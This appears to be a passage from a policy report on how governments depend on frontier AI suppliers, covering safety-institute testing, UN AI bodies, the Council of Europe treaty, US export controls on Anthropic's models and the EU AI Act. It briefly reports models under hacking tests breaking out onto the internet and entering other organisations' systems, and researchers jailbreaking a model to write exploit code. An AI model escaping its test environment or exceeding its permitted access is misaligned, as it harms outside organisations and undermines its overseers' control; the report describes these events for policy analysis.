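Shared methods can help a government read other people's results sceptically. In the UK institute's April test, Mythos Preview completed a simulated attack in 3 of 10 attempts. In May, a newer version completed the same attack in 6 of 10 (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*). If the two versions were equally capable, a gap at least that large would still appear by chance about 37% of the time (Fisher's exact test). The newer version also completed a second simulated attack that no model had finished before, which is a better reason to think it had improved. An official who has followed the network's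 advice on uncertainty would know to check whether a difference could be due to chance.

Testers can also use the methods on any model they can download. The UK institute found that the leading open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed frontier models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. With enough hardware, a small institute could therefore learn roughly what the best closed models could do half a year ago, without needing a developer's permission. Both open models are Chinese, so the network's members may find it easiest to examine models from a country the network excludes.

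This substitute is limited because testing DeepSeek does not show whether Claude's filters will hold, and half a year is a long time for a government worried about its hospitals' computers. A developer's own report does not fill the gap either. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, from a Norwegian research laboratory whose staff know how to read such documents, found that some headline results depended on internal tests, large computing budgets or configurations that outsiders could not get through the public service. It also noted that this was common in the industry and that Anthropic disclosed more than OpenAI and Google on some points.

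Training in common methods is still sensible preparation for access that might come later, because an agency gains very little from a model if it lacks people who can test it properly. ENISA received two frontier models within days of each other, and The Next Web reported that the EU's AI Office had begun enforcement with a team of 36.

### The five questions

| | Shared methods, through the network | Access to models, through separate agreements |
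|---|---|---|
| Change | Members tested models together in ten languages and agreed guidance | Developers opened models early and fixed specific flaws |
| Cost | Staff time and some computing | Developers accept embarrassing findings and repair work, but can refuse the next test |
| Reach | Testers only; no developer has any duty | Developers, by consent |
| Access | Every member can use the methods, and so can everyone else | Each institute needs the developer's agreement, and Washington can intervene |
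| Durability | The language and agent tests went ahead without the United States | Britain lost access to new models, apparently at Washington's request, and regained it when Washington relented |

The network has helped testers coordinate, but suppliers still decide who tests their models. Calling this ratification of dependence would be a stretch, because the members have not endorsed the arrangement and some are building skills that reduce their dependence. But Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute, a British think tank, argued after the Mythos 5.1 report that any UK strategy relying on the institute beyond the next two years was "unserious", since Washington increasingly treats its lead in AI as a security asset. The return of access in the autumn counts against the most pessimistic version of that forecast, but his underlying concern remains, because Washington decided both when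 access ended and when it returned.

Britain can offer developers free expert testing in return for access. Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, judged that its institute had more overall capacity than its American counterpart. Kenya has no institute of that size. The network could help Kenya most quickly if members with access shared what they find. Canada's institute has argued for as much openness as possible, except on matters such as biological weapons or new ways to bypass a model's safeguards. Those exceptions are sensible, but they cover many of the findings a government would most want before using a model.

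## What do the UN's AI bodies and the first AI treaty change?

Kenyan officials can learn something about frontier models without waiting for Britain or Canada to share test results. Since July 2026, they have been able to read a free assessment of AI that 40 scientists wrote for all UN member governments. The General Assembly set up the scientists' panel and a yearly Global Dialogue where governments discuss the panel's reports. The Council of Europe has produced the first AI treaty that can legally bind states.

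### One resolution, two bodies

The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities* (2025), resolution 79/325, sets the rules for both UN bodies. Member states adopted it without a vote in August 2025. The panel's members serve for three years in a personal capacity. They publish one summary report a year, with shorter briefs on single topics when they see a need, and their work must be "policy-relevant but non‑prescriptive". They review existing research and cannot require a company to hand over a model or a safety test.

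The Global Dialogue meets for up to two days a year, alternately in Geneva and New York. Companies, researchers and civil society groups take part alongside governments. The meeting makes no rules. Two co-chairs, one from a developed country and one from a developing country, write a summary of it. But governments have asked the co-chairs of the second Dialogue, in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, to negotiate "common understandings" on the priorities for international AI governance. The Assembly's president gave the task to the UN ambassadors of South Korea and Saint Kitts and Nevis in October, according to the NYU Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026).

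Neither UN body covers military AI. The panel read this limit broadly and also left out chemical and biological risks where they concern the military. But a model that can find software flaws for a hospital's security team can also find them for an army. The White House cited security when it asked developers to hold new models back from British testers, so the UN bodies may have trouble discussing some of the reasons a supplier state gives for restricting access.

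Neither body has a fixed end date. The Assembly may decide whether to continue them when it reviews the Global Digital Compact, the 2024 agreement in which governments first promised to create both. Chatham House's *Can the UN's new AI governance efforts weather the AI race?* (2025) puts the review in 2028 and the NYU center puts it in September 2027, both within the Assembly session that the resolution names. If the review takes place in September 2027, governments could decide the panel's future about halfway through its members' terms.

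The Assembly gave the two bodies no new budget and encouraged donations, which donors must make public. Chatham House reported worries that money from technology companies could compromise the bodies' independence. In July the panel listed four donors, none of which develops frontier models: Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a philanthropic fund that eBay's founder set up.

### How the panel describes dependence

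The panel wrote its preliminary report in about three months, and its first full report is due in 2027. Panel members did not have to endorse every point in the preliminary report. Many of that report's figures on concentration come from work by Stanford HAI and other groups that governments could already read, so its main contribution is a common account of the evidence.

The United Nations panel looked beyond the usual figures on chips and supercomputers and concluded that most governments rely on systems they cannot build, inspect, audit or fully adapt. It found that many rich countries also lack the expertise to assess frontier models. Government experts mainly see the test results that developers choose to share, so confidence in a model's safety depends largely on the developer's goodwill.

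The panel's example from Tigrinya, a language with 7 to 9 million speakers in Eritrea and northern Ethiopia, shows how this can affect patients. Machine translation turned "You have been given intravenous antibiotics" into "You have been given intravenous insecticides". A clinic that spots such a mistake in a closed foreign product can complain, but only the company can correct the model, and Tigrinya speakers are a small market.

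The panel sees open-weight models as a partial remedy. A health ministry could adapt one to Tigrinya and keep patients' data in the country. But a developer that releases a model's weights loses almost all its power to prevent misuse, because anyone can retrain the model to remove its safeguards.

The panel also argued that better global access to compute, support for regional development and investment in more languages would make lagging countries less dependent. It wrote that suppliers would then have less power to coerce these countries by threatening to withdraw computing support, and would gain new markets.

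These two benefits can conflict. If Kenya rents more computing power from American companies, it has more to lose when Washington restricts access, which is how Farrell and Newman's chokepoints form. Wider access reduces a supplier's power over a country only if the country can turn to several suppliers or keep the machines.

### Advice without recommendations

The panel, co-chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa, made no formal recommendations because governments had written that limit into the resolution. One argument for the limit is that rival governments can agree on a description of a problem more easily than on a solution.

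The limit did not satisfy the United States. When the Assembly appointed the panel, the American delegate, Lovelace, objected to the "nontransparent way" of choosing its members, the Inquirer reported. Lovelace also said, "We will not cede authority over AI to international bodies" that authoritarian governments might influence.

The panel did suggest that local data centres, training, preferential access to models, credits for computing time and a global fund might help. It also called a UN platform for talks between developers and governments a promising option. Almost all of its ideas for reducing dependence would increase the supply of AI or the skills to use it, and none would require suppliers to keep serving customers or to give notice before cutting them off.

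### What governments asked for

Before the first Dialogue, in July 2026, the organisers received more than 1,500 submissions. Tanner and colleagues found that governments were the only group to rank capacity-building (training, computing power, data and institutions) first, while most other groups put safety first.

A supplier can meet the governments' first priority by doing more of what it already does to win customers, such as training officials, handing out cloud credits and opening a data centre. Safety is more likely to require a company to delay a release or disclose something embarrassing. If the Dialogue follows the governments' ranking, companies will probably be glad to cooperate, and the resulting agreements will probably be shallow in Downs and colleagues' sense.

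The ranking is still reasonable for the governments that made it. A ministry in Nairobi cannot regulate OpenAI, but it can make good use of ten more engineers. Some could learn to test models, which would help the ministry bargain with suppliers.

The technology industry association CCIA (2026) asked for industry to take part "on equal footing with governments". This would formally bring frontier developers into the discussion without obliging them to do anything.

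Attendance in Geneva was high. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* reports more than 3,000 participants and delegations from 163 countries, while EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026) gives more than 4,200 people from nearly 170 states. The United States took part at working level, so Aneja and Gupta (2026) go too far in describing it as absent in *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, but they are right that its limited role sent a political signal.

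The delegations' statements differed most on human rights. The European Union, Australia and Uruguay called for AI that respects international human rights law. The Group of 77 and China, which speaks for most developing countries, did not mention human rights, nor did Japan or Türkiye. EJIL: Talk! concluded that the only common theme that might produce commitments was access to technology and the ability to govern it.

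The co-chairs' summary, published in September, supports that reading. The UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists four areas of emerging agreement, including the need to build countries' capacity as well as their access. The co-chairs also recorded continuing disagreement about the scope, priorities and institutional forms of AI governance.

### Would wider access deepen dependence?

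McNeil (2026), in *UN Scientific Panel Warns of AI Concentration, But UN’s Vision Entrenches It*, finds a contradiction in the UN's approach. The UN treats the spread of AI as necessary for development, and because poorer countries cannot pay for the infrastructure, it encourages private investment. That investment mostly leads back to the companies whose dominance worries the panel, even when a domestic firm owns the data centre.

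In its submission, the Manushya Foundation, a civil society group, makes the related complaint that calling the problem a "divide" between countries hides the small set of companies that benefit. This is only partly fair, because the panel named the dominant chip companies and noted that private firms make many of the decisions about safeguards and access. But the panel's proposed remedies focus on countries that lack AI rather than on companies that control it.

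McNeil applies the argument to the Global Fund on AI, which the UN secretary-general has proposed and which the panel said might help. If technology companies contribute computing time, models and training instead of cash, the fund could tie poorer countries more closely to those companies.

The secretary-general's financing options are all voluntary, according to Digital Watch's *UN Secretary-General report outlines voluntary financing options for AI capacity building*. Large technology platforms could give 0.01–0.05% of the value of certain transactions, digital asset exchanges could contribute, or development banks could share the cost. Even at 0.05%, the platforms would need $2 trillion of qualifying transactions to raise $1 billion. The panel's report projects that the largest American cloud companies will have about $770 billion of capital spending in 2026, or roughly $1 billion every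 half day.

A fund of that size could not build an alternative supply chain, but the form of its grants would still matter. With $10 million in cash, Kenya could buy chips, hire engineers, rent from the cheapest cloud provider or pool the money with Tanzania and Uganda. With $10 million in credits from one cloud company, it would build its systems on that company's services and have to pay for those services itself when the credits ran out.

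UN agencies do not always send countries to the largest suppliers. The UN Development Programme is testing an alternative to the major American cloud companies with a group called DFINITY, according to Axios' *UN agency tests alternative to major cloud giants* (2026). One possible use is AI analysis of medical scans from about 200,000 patients, with the data under government control. DFINITY's founder warns about a foreign "kill switch", but those warnings also help promote its product. Because DFINITY is itself a supplier, the trial may only replace one dependence with another, though it gives governments another seller to bargain with.

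McNeil's argument is better as a criticism of what the UN omits than as an explanation of what causes dependence. Governments were building data centres with American partners before either UN body existed, and most would have continued without those bodies. A clinic that reads scans with a foreign model may also serve its patients better than one with no model. McNeil accepts that the UN cannot redistribute control of AI by decree, but the UN could promote adoption and also ask for better terms, such as cash instead of credits or notice before a service ends.

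### The case for evidence first

Supporters of the UN bodies argue that governments need shared facts and a place to meet before they can agree on rules. On its page for the *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, the UN promises that every country will have a seat at the table of AI "for the first time". The ITU has long given each member state a vote, but its mandate ties its AI work to telecommunications. The Dialogue can discuss safety, human rights and access together, which matters to the 118 countries that, by a UN trade agency's count, take no part in the major discussions of AI governance.

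The best precedent for this defence is climate policy. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), another UN scientific body, published its first assessment in 1990, and governments agreed a climate convention two years later. The shared evidence helped governments reach that agreement but did not make them cut emissions quickly, and global emissions have risen since.

The AI panel also has less access to evidence than climate scientists do. Anyone with the right instruments can measure carbon dioxide in the air, but much of the evidence about a frontier model is inside the company that trained it. The panel's summaries of published research help ministries that have no staff to read it, but they don't reveal what developers know privately.

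The panel's independence has also attracted doubts. Oweke, who used to negotiate on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries, points out in *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that four of the 40 members work mainly for large American technology companies. The resolution allows no more than two members of the same nationality or from the same employer, but employees of several American companies can still serve. Excluding all such employees would remove some of the people who know most about frontier models. Candidates must disclose conflicts of interest, and members must keep doing so.

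Governments also disagreed about how much influence they should have over the panel. Developing countries wanted a loose link, and richer countries strongly opposed it. In the IPCC, governments help to choose the questions and approve the summaries, so they have a reason to accept the results. The AI panel's members choose their own working methods. This lets them publish every year instead of every six or seven, but it also makes it easier for a government to ignore a finding it dislikes. Oweke thinks the panel can still earn authority if it is open about how it selects evidence and reviews drafts.

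Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) expects the Dialogue to be most useful to countries other than the United States and China. It reports a proposal for a "Dialogue of Dialogues", which would connect smaller groups of countries that already work together. Some groups could pool computing power, while others could write common rules on deepfakes or child abuse images. Costa Rica suggested that governments aim to have shared terms, comparable risk categories and compatible AI incident reports by 2027.

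Such a group could affect suppliers without their consent. If 30 ministries put the same incident form in their purchasing contracts, OpenAI would face one request from 30 customers instead of 30 different requests that it could negotiate separately. Ministries could already do this without the Dialogue, but it gives them a convenient place to find one another.

### A treaty with room for exceptions

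The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law opened for signature in September 2024. The European Union, the United States, Britain, Israel and six smaller European states signed on the first day. Canada, Japan, Switzerland and Ukraine followed in the first half of 2025. Japan is on both sides of the split in Geneva because it signed a human rights treaty on AI but left human rights out of its statement.

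Signing does not bind a state to the convention's duties. The convention enters into force roughly three months after five signatories have ratified it, including at least three members of the Council of Europe. A year after the first signatures, no state had ratified it. Ratifications since September 2025 may have brought it into force, or closer to it. Slow starts are common. The Council's 1981 data protection convention took more than four years to enter into force, and it now has more than 50 parties, including Senegal and Mauritius.

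States that ratify the AI convention must apply it to their public authorities and to companies acting for those authorities. Suppose a Norwegian welfare office uses an AI system to help decide who gets benefits. Norway would have to assess the risks to claimants' rights, keep records and give people a way to challenge decisions. If the office used a chatbot, it would have to tell people they were talking to a machine.

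A state can either apply the convention's rules directly to companies that act on their own account, such as a bank that uses AI to decide on loans, or take "other appropriate measures" against the same risks. It declares its choice and may change it later. According to press reports during the negotiations, the United States wanted companies left out unless a state opted in, while the European Commission wanted them covered. The two options are a compromise that made it easier for the United States to sign.

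The treaty has further exceptions, and together they leave little that would affect a frontier developer in California:

- Research and development is exempt until a system is available for use, unless testing could itself interfere with people's rights. Most training falls under this exception.
- States do not have to apply the convention to activities that protect their national security, although other international law still applies. This could cover work for an intelligence agency.
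- National defence is outside the convention altogether.
- Where the developer sells to other companies or the public, the United States could rely on "other appropriate measures", possibly laws it already has.

Sales to civilian public authorities remain, but the main duty there falls on the authority. A welfare office could pass some of that duty on by requiring documentation from its supplier. A large buyer might get the documentation, but a small country's ministry might have to accept the supplier's standard contract.

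The United States signed the convention under Biden but is also unlikely to ratify it, because the current administration rejects global governance of AI. The treaty would probably change little in the EU, which plans to implement it through the AI Act, because the Act already places duties directly on companies. The convention could matter more in signatories without a general AI law, such as Moldova, where it would give citizens rights against their own government's use of AI. Those rights are worth having, even though they wouldn't change how OpenAI or Google trains a model.

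Kenya can join the convention only by invitation, as can any other state outside the Council of Europe that did not help negotiate it. Eleven outside states did help, none of them African. The Council can invite a state only after the convention enters into force and all its parties agree.

### The five questions

| | UN scientific panel | Global Dialogue | Council of Europe convention |
|---|---|---|---|
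| Change | Governments share one account of the evidence; no clear case of a developer changing course | New contacts and a common interest in access; no commitments from suppliers | Could change how some governments use AI; little effect likely on frontier developers |
| Cost | Members' time and donors' money | Travel and staff time | Risk assessments, records and remedies in public services |
| Reach | Nobody accepts duties | Nobody accepts duties | Public authorities; each state decides how to treat companies |
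| Access | Anyone can read the reports; no right to companies' data | Every UN member has a seat, with no right to models or chips | No right to models; states that did not negotiate need an invitation |
| Durability | Both UN bodies can continue without Washington; the Assembly can reconsider them from September 2027 | Same as the panel | Would bind the states that ratify, whether or not the United States does |

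The UN bodies have not ratified technical dependence so far. The panel described it as a problem, and the Dialogue has approved no supply arrangement. The proposed fund could ratify dependence if it accepts suppliers' products as donations and lets the suppliers set the terms.

The second Dialogue will be a better test than the first because its co-chairs have to produce something governments agree on. If governments agreed in New York only that every country needs more AI capacity, suppliers would not have to change anything. Governments could instead agree that suppliers should report serious incidents to every affected country, or give warning before withdrawing a service. That statement would not be binding either, but an official in Nairobi could quote it in the next contract negotiation, and governments could ask at each later Dialogue which companies had complied.

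## What has made frontier developers change course?

Delegates at the Global Dialogue can ask whether a company has kept a promise, but unlike national governments, they cannot penalise one that hasn't. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department barred foreigners from using Anthropic's two most advanced models, and by that night nobody in the world could use them. If international bodies matter to frontier developers, some of the biggest recent changes in those companies' behaviour should trace back to such a body.

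### Eighteen days in June

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. US officials had tried and failed to get the company to delay the release, according to an administration official in Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI*. Since Anthropic had refused this request before it received an order, there is little doubt that the order caused the shutdown.

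The order came on Friday 12 June at 5:21 p.m. Washington time, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, wrote that Anthropic now needed an export licence before any foreign national could use either model, including foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company had about 90 minutes to comply, according to the law firm Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). It could not check its users' nationality that quickly, so it shut both models off for everyone. Anthropic's older models kept working, so a ministry in Nairobi that used Fable would have lost its best model overnight but not the whole service.

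This began when Amazon researchers found a way past Fable's safeguards. They got the model to identify flaws in software and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws, and that every model the company tested could write the same exploit code. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts also signed an open letter calling the threat overstated.

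The official who spoke to Axios gave another reason, which was to keep the models locked down until the government had strengthened its own computer systems. That reason doesn't depend on how serious the Amazon finding was, and it fits Mythos 5, with its few vetted users, better than it fits Fable 5.

The legal basis was also doubtful. Export control experts told the Miami Herald that companies generally don't export AI models. Customers use them remotely, and the export regulations don't control remote access. Anthropic complied anyway because the letter threatened criminal and civil penalties.

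On 26 June the Commerce Department let Anthropic give Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations, all of them American. Lutnick withdrew the controls completely on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day.

In between, Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that detects and blocks dangerous requests. It stops the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases, but it also blocks programmers' harmless requests more often. According to Anthropic, the US testing institute, CAISI, examined the old and new safeguards and found them extraordinarily strong. If the old safeguards were already that strong, the shutdown may not have made the model much safer.

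Anthropic also promised the US government four things:

- Early access to any model that advances the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to its safeguards, so that officials can test both before a broad release.
- Quick warnings about serious jailbreaks and patterns of misuse.
- Staff and computing power for joint research.
- Work with the government and other developers on a shared, voluntary standard for security and testing.

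No foreign government has a claim under any of these promises. Lutnick kept the right to bring the controls back "should circumstances change or should Anthropic fail to adhere to its commitments." Spencer Fane points out that the settlement sets no criteria for doing so and gives Anthropic no right to notice, a hearing or an appeal.

Anthropic has since started to draft a common scale for jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft and Google. It would score how far a jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little effort it needs and how easily someone could find it. Anthropic says the Amazon technique would score low on the first two measures. The scale might prevent another shutdown over a minor flaw, but the companies writing it would be using it to score their own failures.

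### A voluntary scheme with a threat behind it

Ten days before the letter, President Trump had signed the order in Federal Register's *Executive Order 14409* (2026), which created a voluntary scheme for testing models before release. A&O Shearman's *Trump administration issues executive order on AI and cybersecurity* attributes the change of policy to the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber. The White House had abruptly postponed a nearly identical order in late May, according to Lennett (2026), in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*. The scheme has four steps:

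1. The director of the National Security Agency uses a classified test to set the level of hacking ability that makes a model a "covered frontier model".
2. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is building reaches that level.
3. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before any other trusted partner gets the model.
4. The developer and the government choose those partners together.

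The government reportedly wanted 90 days but cut the period after lobbying, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) pointed out that the scheme would have gaps if major developers declined to join, because the order rules out any mandatory licence.

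After 12 June, refusing a government request looked riskier because companies had just seen what could follow. Later that month, OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners at the government's request (Sobhan 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, complained that the process wasn't quite optimal. The scheme's rules did not exist yet, so the government was getting companies to comply by asking.

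An official said the rules were final on 3 August, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* (2026). By 13 October the government had not published them. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, calls the result a de facto licensing system and lists questions outsiders could not answer, including whether the rules stop developers from sharing models with foreign governments. In the preceding weeks, British testers had lost and regained early access without seeing the rules that might have governed it.

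### A law that 27 states made together

The European Union works much more slowly. EU governments gave the AI Act final approval in May 2024, but the European Commission could not enforce the rules on general-purpose models until 2 August 2026, 803 days later. The Commission can now demand documents, test a model itself, restrict its sale in the EU and fine its developer.

Over the summer, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that models undergoing hacking tests had broken out onto the public internet and entered other organisations' systems without permission, according to Yicai's *两家美国人工智能公司面临欧盟正式调查* (2026). The victims included Hugging Face, which hosts open-weight models. By 14 October the European Commission's AI Office was looking into the incidents, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). Formal investigations could open as early as December.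 On 6 December the Commission was still assessing the companies' replies, according to Stanciuc's *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (2026).

The companies may have a good defence. The AI Act exempts some research and testing, and Constantin (2026) reported in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that some lawyers argue this covers what happens in a developer's own tests. If they are right, the law does not apply to the type of accident that prompted the inquiry. So far the Commission has obtained answers to its questions, but nobody has shown that the questions led either company to change its tests.

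Even so, the AI Act is the strongest example of enforceable coordination. In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy argued in a joint paper that developers of general-purpose models should regulate themselves through codes of conduct. The paper shows what they would have preferred, but they ended up accepting binding duties, including for France's own Mistral. The law also applies to American and Chinese companies that had no part in making it. Few of the 27 member states, acting alone, could have imposed such terms on OpenAI, because a company can afford to leave a small market.

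This is hard for other bodies to copy. The EU has its own court, its laws apply directly in every member state, and its single market has about 450 million people. Governments built these over decades for reasons unrelated to AI. The ITU and the UN have nothing like them, and a group of African or Asian states that wanted the same influence would first need a common market that companies would not be willing to leave.

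Another major limit on the EU's power is that it can set conditions for companies that want to sell in Europe but cannot make them sell there. When Washington cut off Mythos 5 and Fable 5, European customers lost them too, and the AI Act gave them no remedy. Some European lawmakers called Washington's ability to do this a "kill switch". The EU's cybersecurity agency, which was still waiting for access to Mythos, had to wait longer. The 27 states have coordinated on how foreign models must behave, but they still depend on the United States, which decides whether they get those models.

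### From chips to rented computing power

The US government has controlled exports of AI hardware for longer than exports of AI models. Both the Biden and Trump administrations have restricted chip sales to China. The diffusion rule, which the Biden administration published on 13 January 2025, would have gone much further by limiting how many advanced chips most countries could buy. It also covered the weights of some closed models but exempted weights that a developer had already published, as *The Open-Weight Paradox* explains. The Trump administration dropped the rule in May 2025, two days before companies were due to comply.

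Just Security distinguishes a model's weights from its outputs, the text or code it produces for a user. A customer who only receives outputs depends on the company for each request. The diffusion rule dealt with weights, but the June letter applied export law to ordinary customers, which is why its legal basis was so uncertain.

Chinese developers found ways to use American chips outside China. One was through overseas subsidiaries, a loophole closed by an emergency rule change that Chris McGuire, a former White House official, discussed with ChinaTalk in June 2026. Another was to rent chips in foreign data centres, which avoids importing them. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes a US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 and requires licences for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to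 Chinese companies. Because the licence applies to the chip, the government does not have to argue that renting out computing power is itself an export. A data-centre operator in Malaysia, for example, may have to choose between Chinese customers and new Nvidia chips.

Moonshot, the Chinese company that makes the Kimi models, expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses this access entirely, according to unnamed sources in *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, November 2026). This worst-case forecast comes from people who may want the rule relaxed, and the rule is too new for anyone to check the forecast.

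If the forecast is roughly right, the rule will also affect countries it does not mention. The strongest open-weight models are Chinese, so a ministry in Nairobi that planned to use one as a backup would see it fall behind American models faster. In Keohane and Nye's terms, a control aimed at China would make Kenya more vulnerable to the United States.

### Anthropic delays its own training

On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had postponed pretraining its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of data. Amodei said no particular incident had caused the delay. Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical employees to work such as alignment, which means getting models to behave as people intend (Rojas, 2026, *Anthropic delays next frontier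 Claude model pretraining to January*).

Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, quotes Amodei calling a six-week delay "very substantial". The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, modelled the delay and estimated that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. Both judgments can be right, because six weeks is a long delay for one company, but its competitors are still training their models.

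The delay is odd because it was partly meant to improve security, and nine months earlier Anthropic had dropped the pledge in its safety framework to pause training until its security was good enough. A company can do more than it has promised, but nobody outside Anthropic decides whether the safeguards are good enough for training to start in January. The company also went public on 19 November, after raising $81 billion, so it now has many new shareholders who may not want it to wait.

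Amodei asked for laws rather than more promises of this sort. Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, reported that the proposals include mandatory tests by government agencies or licensed outsiders, evaluators inside each company with "employee-like access", and a ban on training or releasing models past certain thresholds unless safety also improves. Amodei still opposed stopping AI development, arguing that authoritarian states must not build AI first. OpenAI also called for guardrails, according to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*.

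These proposals were addressed to the US Congress. The AI Futures Project had earlier sketched a plan in which an international agreement came before serious domestic regulation. Its *How to pace the US frontier* argues that it may be good to start with domestic regulation and expand later, partly because slowing American companies would also slow Chinese ones. That effect depends on how much Chinese developers learn from American models, which is disputed.

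### Did international talks feed any of these decisions?

| Act | Actor | Days to effect | Conduct changed | International body involved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion rule, January 2025 | Biden administration | Never applied; dropped after four months | None clearly | None |
| Voluntary access scheme, 2 June 2026 | White House | 62 until an official called the rules final | OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 at the government's request before the rules existed | None |
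| Letter on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, 12 June 2026 | US Commerce Department | 0 (about 90 minutes) | Anthropic withdrew both models worldwide, added a classifier and promised Washington early access | None; British testers had already examined Fable's safeguards |
| End of those controls, 30 June 2026 | US Commerce Department | 1 | Fable 5 returned worldwide | None known; G7 leaders had discussed access |
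| Power to enforce the AI Act, 2 August 2026 | 27 EU states, through the Commission | 803 from the law's approval; first known inquiry within 73 more | OpenAI and Anthropic answered questions; no fine by 6 December | The EU itself |
| Rule on remote access to chips, 19 November 2026 | US Commerce Department | Too early to tell | Moonshot expects slower releases if it loses all access | None |
| Delay of training, announced 30 November 2026 | Anthropic | 0 | Pretraining moved back by at least six weeks | None |

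The G7 had the best opportunity to influence the June episode. Bloomberg's *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) reported that Lutnick travelled to France with President Trump for the group's summit while the models were offline. Chatham House describes attempts there to renegotiate a "trusted partners" scheme for access to the most advanced AI. But the first organisations to get Mythos 5 back were all American, and they did so nine days after the heads of the AI companies had lunch with the G7 leaders. Lutnick's stated reasons for lifting the controls concerned Anthropic's commitments to Washington, not the allies' complaints.

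Those complaints could still have helped. Kerry (2026), in *The Trump administration's embargo on Anthropic's latest models scorches its hopes*, compares the cutoff to the Snowden disclosures, which came when Kerry was acting commerce secretary. Kerry pressed the White House to consider the damage to American companies abroad, and in 2014 it added safeguards for foreigners. The Trump administration also wants to export American AI, so it may have worried about losing customers this time too. If so, the pressure came from the market, and foreign governments could have applied it without a summit.

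The safety institutes contributed evidence. British and American testers and private groups had spent weeks trying to break Fable's safeguards before its release, and none had found a method that worked broadly. The Commerce Department still acted on a single narrow finding. CAISI's later tests probably made it easier to lift the controls, but CAISI is part of the Commerce Department and was doing the work for its own government.

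International talks have changed the conduct of one important supplier, ASML, though not through any of the bodies created for AI. In 2023, after negotiations with Washington, the Netherlands and Japan restricted exports of advanced chipmaking machines, and ASML lost the right to sell some machines to China that it would otherwise have sold. The three governments coordinated these limits on supply among themselves rather than through the Wassenaar Arrangement, a standing body for export controls that needs the agreement of all its members, including Russia.

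Kerry wants the US government to review the most advanced models through the G7 and the network of safety institutes instead of surprising its allies. That would test both bodies, because Washington would have to accept their findings before cutting off anyone's access. In September, the White House did the opposite when it asked that new models be kept from British testers.

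## Are Pax Silica and the World AI Cooperation Organization more than supply arrangements?

On 25 June 2026, while the United States was still barring foreigners from Fable 5, it and 34 other governments signed a statement in Washington saying they intended to expand access to AI computing power. Three weeks later, 29 governments signed an agreement in Shanghai to set up the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO). The two groups are the obvious candidates for institutions that merely ratify technical dependence, because a supplier state leads each one.

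### What Pax Silica's members signed

The State Department launched Pax Silica on 12 December 2025 with a short, non-binding declaration, reprinted in NE Global's *U.S. launches “Pax Silica” initiative to unleash AI potential*. The signatories "encourage efforts" to work together across the AI supply chain, from minerals and energy to chips, data centres and frontier models. They also want to coordinate how they enforce controls on sensitive technology. The declaration does not mention China, but the Atlantic Council's *Three elements Trump’s ‘Pax Silica’ needs to succeed* (2026) describes the aim as building a coalition to compete with China on AI supply chains.

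For a dependent state, the most important sentence in the declaration is the signatories' statement that they "will endeavor to provide access to trusted partners to the full stack" of AI technology. They did not define a trusted partner, name anyone to decide who qualifies, or promise notice before a supplier withdraws access. Exactly six months later, the Commerce Department barred all foreigners from Anthropic's two best models. Japan, South Korea, Britain, Australia and India had signed the declaration by then, but their citizens lost access too.

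India had joined in February, during the New Delhi summit, but the European Union took longer. Agence Europe's *Pax Silica* reported that EU member states failed to approve the plan on 27 March and still had no new date on 16 April. Newswav's *The EU is set to join US-led chip alliance 'Pax Silica'* reported that France and several other countries wanted to know who would run the initiative and whether it would limit the EU's own decisions on export controls and foreign investment. The Commission signed on 25 June, after confirming with the State Department that the declaration was not legally binding. The EU could join easily because the declaration required so little of it.

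The other nine newcomers that month were Argentina, Chile, Costa Rica, El Salvador, Germany, Greece, Kazakhstan, the Netherlands and Panama. Taiwan endorsed the principles in a separate statement.

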